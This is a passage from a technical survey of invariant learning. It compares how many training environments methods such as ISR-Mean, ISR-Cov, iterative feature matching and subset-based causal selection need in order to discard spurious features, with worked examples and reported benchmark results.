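The invariant features cancel in both differences. The first algorithm, ISR-Mean, finds the subspace that the mean differences span, projects the data onto its orthogonal complement, and runs ERM on the projected data. With $d_s+1$ affinely independent spurious means, the differences span every spurious direction, so only invariant features remain. With fewer environments, the differences span $E-1$ directions and leave $d_s+1-E$ spurious ones, which equals the rank in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction of a surviving predictor.

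ISR-Mean therefore still needs $d_s+1$ environments, but it works reliably with that many. It needs no condition on the variances, so it solves the earlier counterexample with one spurious feature and variances of 1 and 3, where IRM fails with two environments. It also can't get stuck in a local minimum, because it consists of an eigendecomposition followed by a convex fit.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses the difference between covariance matrices and needs only two environments with different spurious variances. One pair of means reveals only one direction of change, while one pair of covariance matrices can reveal all $d_s$. The count of two depends on the model's assumption that a single number $\sigma_e^2$ scales the variance of every spurious feature. If the variance of only three of ten spurious features changes, the covariance difference has rank 3, and ISR-Cov can't distinguish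 the other seven from invariant features.

Both algorithms also assume more about the invariant features than IRM does. ISR-Mean requires their mean within each class to be the same in every environment, and ISR-Cov requires the same of their covariance. Without this assumption, the algorithms can discard the features they are supposed to keep. If the cows in one country are larger than in the other, ISR-Mean treats body size as spurious. In Arjovsky and colleagues' two-input example, which IRM solves, all means are zero and the difference between the covariance matrices of the inputs is

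$$10\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has full rank, so comparing covariances would leave no feature at all.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on linear problems with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, 10,000 samples per environment and two to ten environments. When all environments had the same spurious variance, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor with more than five environments, and IRM needed more environments than that. When the spurious variance differed between environments, ISR-Cov matched the optimal predictor with two or more environments, while the other methods' results hardly changed.

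They also applied the algorithms to features from trained neural networks. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-performing group when a new linear classifier replaces the last layer of a network trained with ERM. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often occur with the label "contradiction".

| Dataset | Original network | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
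| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

These are large gains, although ISR-Cov lowered the average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%. However, they are weak evidence about the environment count, because the algorithms received the shortcut itself as the environment label. The two environments in Waterbirds were the images with a water background and those with a land background, so the difference between the class means points almost directly at the background. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when the background was known for only 10% of the training images.

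### More than two classes

A problem with $k$ classes offers $k$ sets of mean differences instead of one. Wang and colleagues therefore claim that $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ environments are enough, since each class contributes $E-1$ differences and the method needs $d_s$ independent ones in total:

$$(E-1)\,k\ \ge\ d_s .$$

With twelve spurious dimensions and four classes, this would take four environments instead of thirteen. In the binary model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the count stays at $d_s+1$ because the second class's means are the negatives of the first class's means, so the differences between its means point along the same lines.

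The inequality is sufficient only if the differences from different classes are linearly independent. The paper's assumption doesn't ensure this, because it only requires the means themselves to span enough dimensions. Suppose there are two spurious features, and the first class has means $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in two environments while the second class has $(3,0)$ and $(3,1)$. The means span the plane, so the assumption holds and two environments should be enough. But both classes move by $(0,1)$, so invariance learning doesn't remove the first spurious feature, which separates the classes well in both environments. This pattern is likely in practice, because a brighter camera or a different scanner shifts all classes in much the same way.

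The regression version of the algorithm also needs $d_s+1$ environments, although it solves an easier problem. In its model the label is an exact linear function of the invariant features, so adding spurious features can't improve the prediction. With unlimited data, least squares on the pooled data from two typical environments would find the right predictor.

### Matching in rounds

Chen and colleagues' iterative feature matching needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with $d_s$. They assume that the covariance of the spurious features in each environment is the sum of an arbitrary covariance matrix and a random one, $G_eG_e^\top$, where the entries of $G_e$ are independent standard Gaussians. The random part guarantees that the environments differ in every spurious direction. Within each class, the invariant features must again have the same mean and covariance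 in every environment.

The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. Using the first group, it finds the highest-dimensional projection whose features have the same second moments, given the label, in every environment of the group. It repeats this on the projected features with each new group until only $d_c$ dimensions are left, then trains an ordinary classifier on them.

A rough count of equations, similar to the paper's, shows why a few environments per round are enough. A $k$-dimensional subspace of a $K$-dimensional space has $k(K-k)$ free parameters, and each environment after the first imposes $k(k+1)/2$ equations. For $K=100$ and $k=50$, there are 2,500 parameters and each additional environment imposes 1,275 equations, so three environments rule out every 50-dimensional spurious subspace. Ruling out a single spurious direction takes many more environments, because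 it has 99 parameters and each additional environment imposes only one equation.

So the first round leaves at most 49 spurious dimensions. By the same count, further groups of three reduce these to 24, 11, 5, 2 and finally 0. This takes 18 environments in total, whereas IRM needs at least 101. If the algorithm used all 18 environments at once, it would have 17 equations for 99 unknowns, so many spurious directions would still match. It avoids this by fixing the surviving subspace before it uses the next group, so the environments in that group can't influence which subspace survives.

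The total number of environments the proof needs is closer to $(\log d_s)^2$ than to the logarithmic total Chen and colleagues describe, because the main lemma requires on the order of $\log d_s$ environments in each of about $\log d_s$ rounds.

Neither number is a minimum, because two environments are enough under the same assumptions. The difference between the covariance matrices of any two environments has rank $d_s$, and an appendix of the paper proves that the optimal invariant predictor can be recovered from this difference. IRM can still fail on these data with up to $d_s$ environments. The paper calls the two-environment method extremely brittle and favors feature matching because it extends to neural networks. If the covariance of the invariant features varies even slightly between environments, no direction has a difference of exactly zero, and anyone using the two-environment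 method has to guess which of the small differences are noise.

In a simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative matching reached higher accuracy on new environments than ERM and IRM with the same number of training environments, from 3 to 15. Chen and colleagues also added a row of noise pixels to MNIST digits. The noise depended on the digit in the 12 training environments, with a covariance that varied between them, but was unrelated to the digit in the test environments.

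A three-layer network reached a test accuracy of 56.0% with ERM and 56.1% with IRM. Matching the features of the last layer raised accuracy to 65.2%, and matching at every layer with a separate group of environments for each raised it to 75.5%. But using all the environments at every layer did slightly better, at 77.9%. The experiment therefore supports matching features at several layers, but not using separate groups, which the proof relies on.

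### When the learner observes the candidate variables

All of these counts allow for an unknown linear mixture of the features. Fan and colleagues' method instead assumes that each measured variable is either invariant or spurious. Its identification condition is that, for every set of variables that includes a spurious one, the least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments.

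The example with means $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ shows how much it can help to know the right variables. Let all variances be 1 and code the labels as $\pm1$. If the candidates are the original spurious features $u_1$ and $u_2$, the condition fails, because the coefficient on $u_1$ alone is 0.4 in both environments. Suppose instead that the measured variables are the rotated features

$$a=\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

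The coefficient on $a$ alone is then 0.47 in one environment and 0.39 in the other, and the coefficients also differ between environments for every other set that contains $a$ or $b$. The sum $a+b$ is still as stable as $u_1$, but a learner that selects both variables must use the best coefficients for the pair, and those are unequal in both environments. In this case, two environments are enough for two spurious features.

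The data are the same in both versions, so all the extra information comes from the claim that $a$ and $b$ are the right units. If that claim is wrong and $a+b$ is an invariant feature, the method discards $a+b$. The approach therefore suits tables of measured quantities, such as blood pressure and age, better than pixels.

Two environments aren't always enough even then. Fan and colleagues give an example with a cause $X_1$ of variance ½, a label $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ with noise of variance ½, and an effect $X_2=sY$ plus noise of variance 1, where $s$ varies between environments. The best coefficient on $X_2$ alone is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is the same for $s$ and $1/s$. With $s=0.5$ in one environment and $s=2$ in the other, it is 0.4 in both. The rule $0.4X_2$ has squared errors of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two environments, and the correct rule $X_1$ has 0.5 in both, so average training error doesn't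 distinguish them either. A third environment with any other value of $s$ would rule out $0.4X_2$, because the best coefficient there would not be 0.4.

They argue that their condition is close to the weakest possible for a method that uses only linear information. If the data are Gaussian and the condition fails, another set of variables predicts the average label just as consistently across the environments. In this example, a learner could still detect $0.4X_2$ from the difference in error, but only by assuming that the label noise has the same variance in every environment, which their model doesn't assume.

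In a simulation with 12 variables and two environments, Fan and colleagues compared their method with pooled least squares, invariant causal prediction, IRM and another multi-environment regression method. Three variables were causes of the label and three were spurious. With 200 samples per environment, their method's coefficients had a squared error of about 0.1, while the error for pooled least squares stayed near 4 however much data it had. Of these methods, only theirs converged to the true coefficients, even though they tuned the competing invariance methods with knowledge of the right answer.

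However, their algorithm can require a lot of computation because it searches over subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Twelve variables have 4,096 subsets, but 70 variables have about $10^{21}$. For a test with 70 variables, they replaced the search with a smooth approximation that can be optimized by gradient descent but isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

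Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to nonlinear relations between the variables and the label in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*. One neural network predicts the label from selected variables. For each environment, another network tries to predict the remaining error from the same variables, and any success counts as a penalty on the first network. With unrestricted networks, the penalty is zero only if the first network's output equals the average label given the selected variables in every environment. They show that two environments can also be enough in this setting. Representations may only keep or drop each variable, so making the final predictor nonlinear doesn't by itself raise the number of environments needed.

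### Nonlinear representations

In Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the Gaussian features but allow any representation $\Phi$, including nonlinear ones. They construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like ERM in environments far from them.

Suppose that the spurious features have variance 1 in every environment. Given the label, they lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from their mean, $\mu_e$ or $-\mu_e$. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon>1$, around each of these means for every training environment. Inside the balls, the representation passes on only the invariant features. Outside them, it passes on the spurious features too, and the predictor becomes the ERM solution. The fraction of training inputs that fall outside is at most

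$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_s}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right).$$

For $d_s=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, this is about four in a million. A training set of 10,000 examples would most likely contain no such input, making the predictor indistinguishable from the optimal invariant one. Even with unlimited data, the IRMv1 penalty would be extremely small. But in a new environment whose spurious mean is at a distance of 20 from the centre of every ball, inputs lie about $\sqrt{20^2+100}\approx22$ from each centre. This is well outside the radius of 14, so the predictor uses the spurious features on nearly all of them. If the spurious correlation is reversed there, the predictor fails as ERM does.

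In the linear case, each new environment removes a direction everywhere in the space. Here it only adds two balls, centered on the training mean and its negative. With these numbers, the predictor is safe in a new environment if the spurious mean lies in one of these balls, which have a radius of about 10. To guarantee safety for every possible mean of length up to 20, the balls must cover a ball of radius 20, which has $2^{100}$ times the volume of each. Since each environment adds two balls, that takes at least $2^{99}$ environments, or about $6\times10^{29}$. (The volume estimate is not from the paper.) So without some restriction on $\Phi$, the guarantee depends on how much of the space the training environments cover, which a count like $d_s+1$ doesn't measure.

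The theorem shows that the invariance objective doesn't steer a neural network away from this predictor, so any success of IRM with neural networks has to depend partly on the architecture, the optimizer or the similarity of the test environments. The predictor is an artificial construction, and the theorem doesn't show that training would produce it.

### Unlimited computation

The theorems also assume that the learner can solve its optimization problem, however hard it is. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing spurious correlations is computationally hard, even with only two environments, if an unproven assumption about computation holds. In that case, the data can determine the invariant features even though no efficient algorithm can find them.

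Results like this concern the hardest problems in a class. They don't apply to the linear-Gaussian model with different spurious variances, where Wang and colleagues need little more than one eigendecomposition. The efficient methods work because they make strong assumptions. Fan and colleagues assume much less about the distributions, but their method requires an exponential search, and they leave open whether this can be avoided. Even when two environments are enough for an algorithm in theory, a third or fourth might still help in practice.

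### Environments drawn at random

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) and Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) prove lower bounds that hold for every algorithm when environments are drawn at random. Dwork, Hu and Shao call their measure the domain shattering dimension. These bounds concern a different question from the one about $d_s$.

Suppose that 5% of all hospitals use an unusual scanner, and that the training hospitals are a random sample. With 20 hospitals, there is a 36% chance that none of them uses the scanner, in which case no algorithm can learn about it from the data. It takes 59 hospitals to bring this chance below 5%. The number needed here depends on how rare the relevant kind of environment is, not on the number of spurious dimensions.

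Success also means something different when environments are drawn at random. If future hospitals come from the same draw, a learner should use a spurious feature that is equally reliable in every hospital the draw could produce. IRM aims to avoid that feature, in case a future hospital is unlike any of these. An upper bound for random draws therefore can't show that a method finds invariant features. A lower bound for random draws doesn't conflict with the two-environment results above, because those results assume that the two environments differ in the right way.

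### What suitable environments identify

The counts so far treat the invariant features as given. Gu and colleagues study which observed variables invariance identifies when the environments come from interventions on a causal system. They prove that for any nondegenerate interventions on the inputs, some set of variables meets their identification condition. They call these variables the "pragmatic direct causes" of the label. The set depends on which variables the interventions changed, and it matches the true direct causes only if the interventions are varied enough.

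A small example (not from the paper) shows why. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$, let $Y$ cause $X_2$, and let both steps add noise of variance 1. The environments differ only in the variance of $X_1$. The average label given both variables is then

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$$

in every environment. This rule has a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the rule $\hat Y=X_1$. A method that looks for the most accurate invariant rule will therefore keep the effect $X_2$, whether it has two such environments or two hundred. That is the right choice as long as new environments also change only $X_1$, and the wrong one as soon as somebody intervenes on $X_2$.

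Choosing the smallest set of variables with an invariant average label doesn't solve the problem, because the empty set qualifies too. Invariant causal prediction does better because only $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ pass its stricter test, so it returns the variable they share, $X_1$. However, predicting from $X_1$ alone doubles the squared error in all the environments seen so far.
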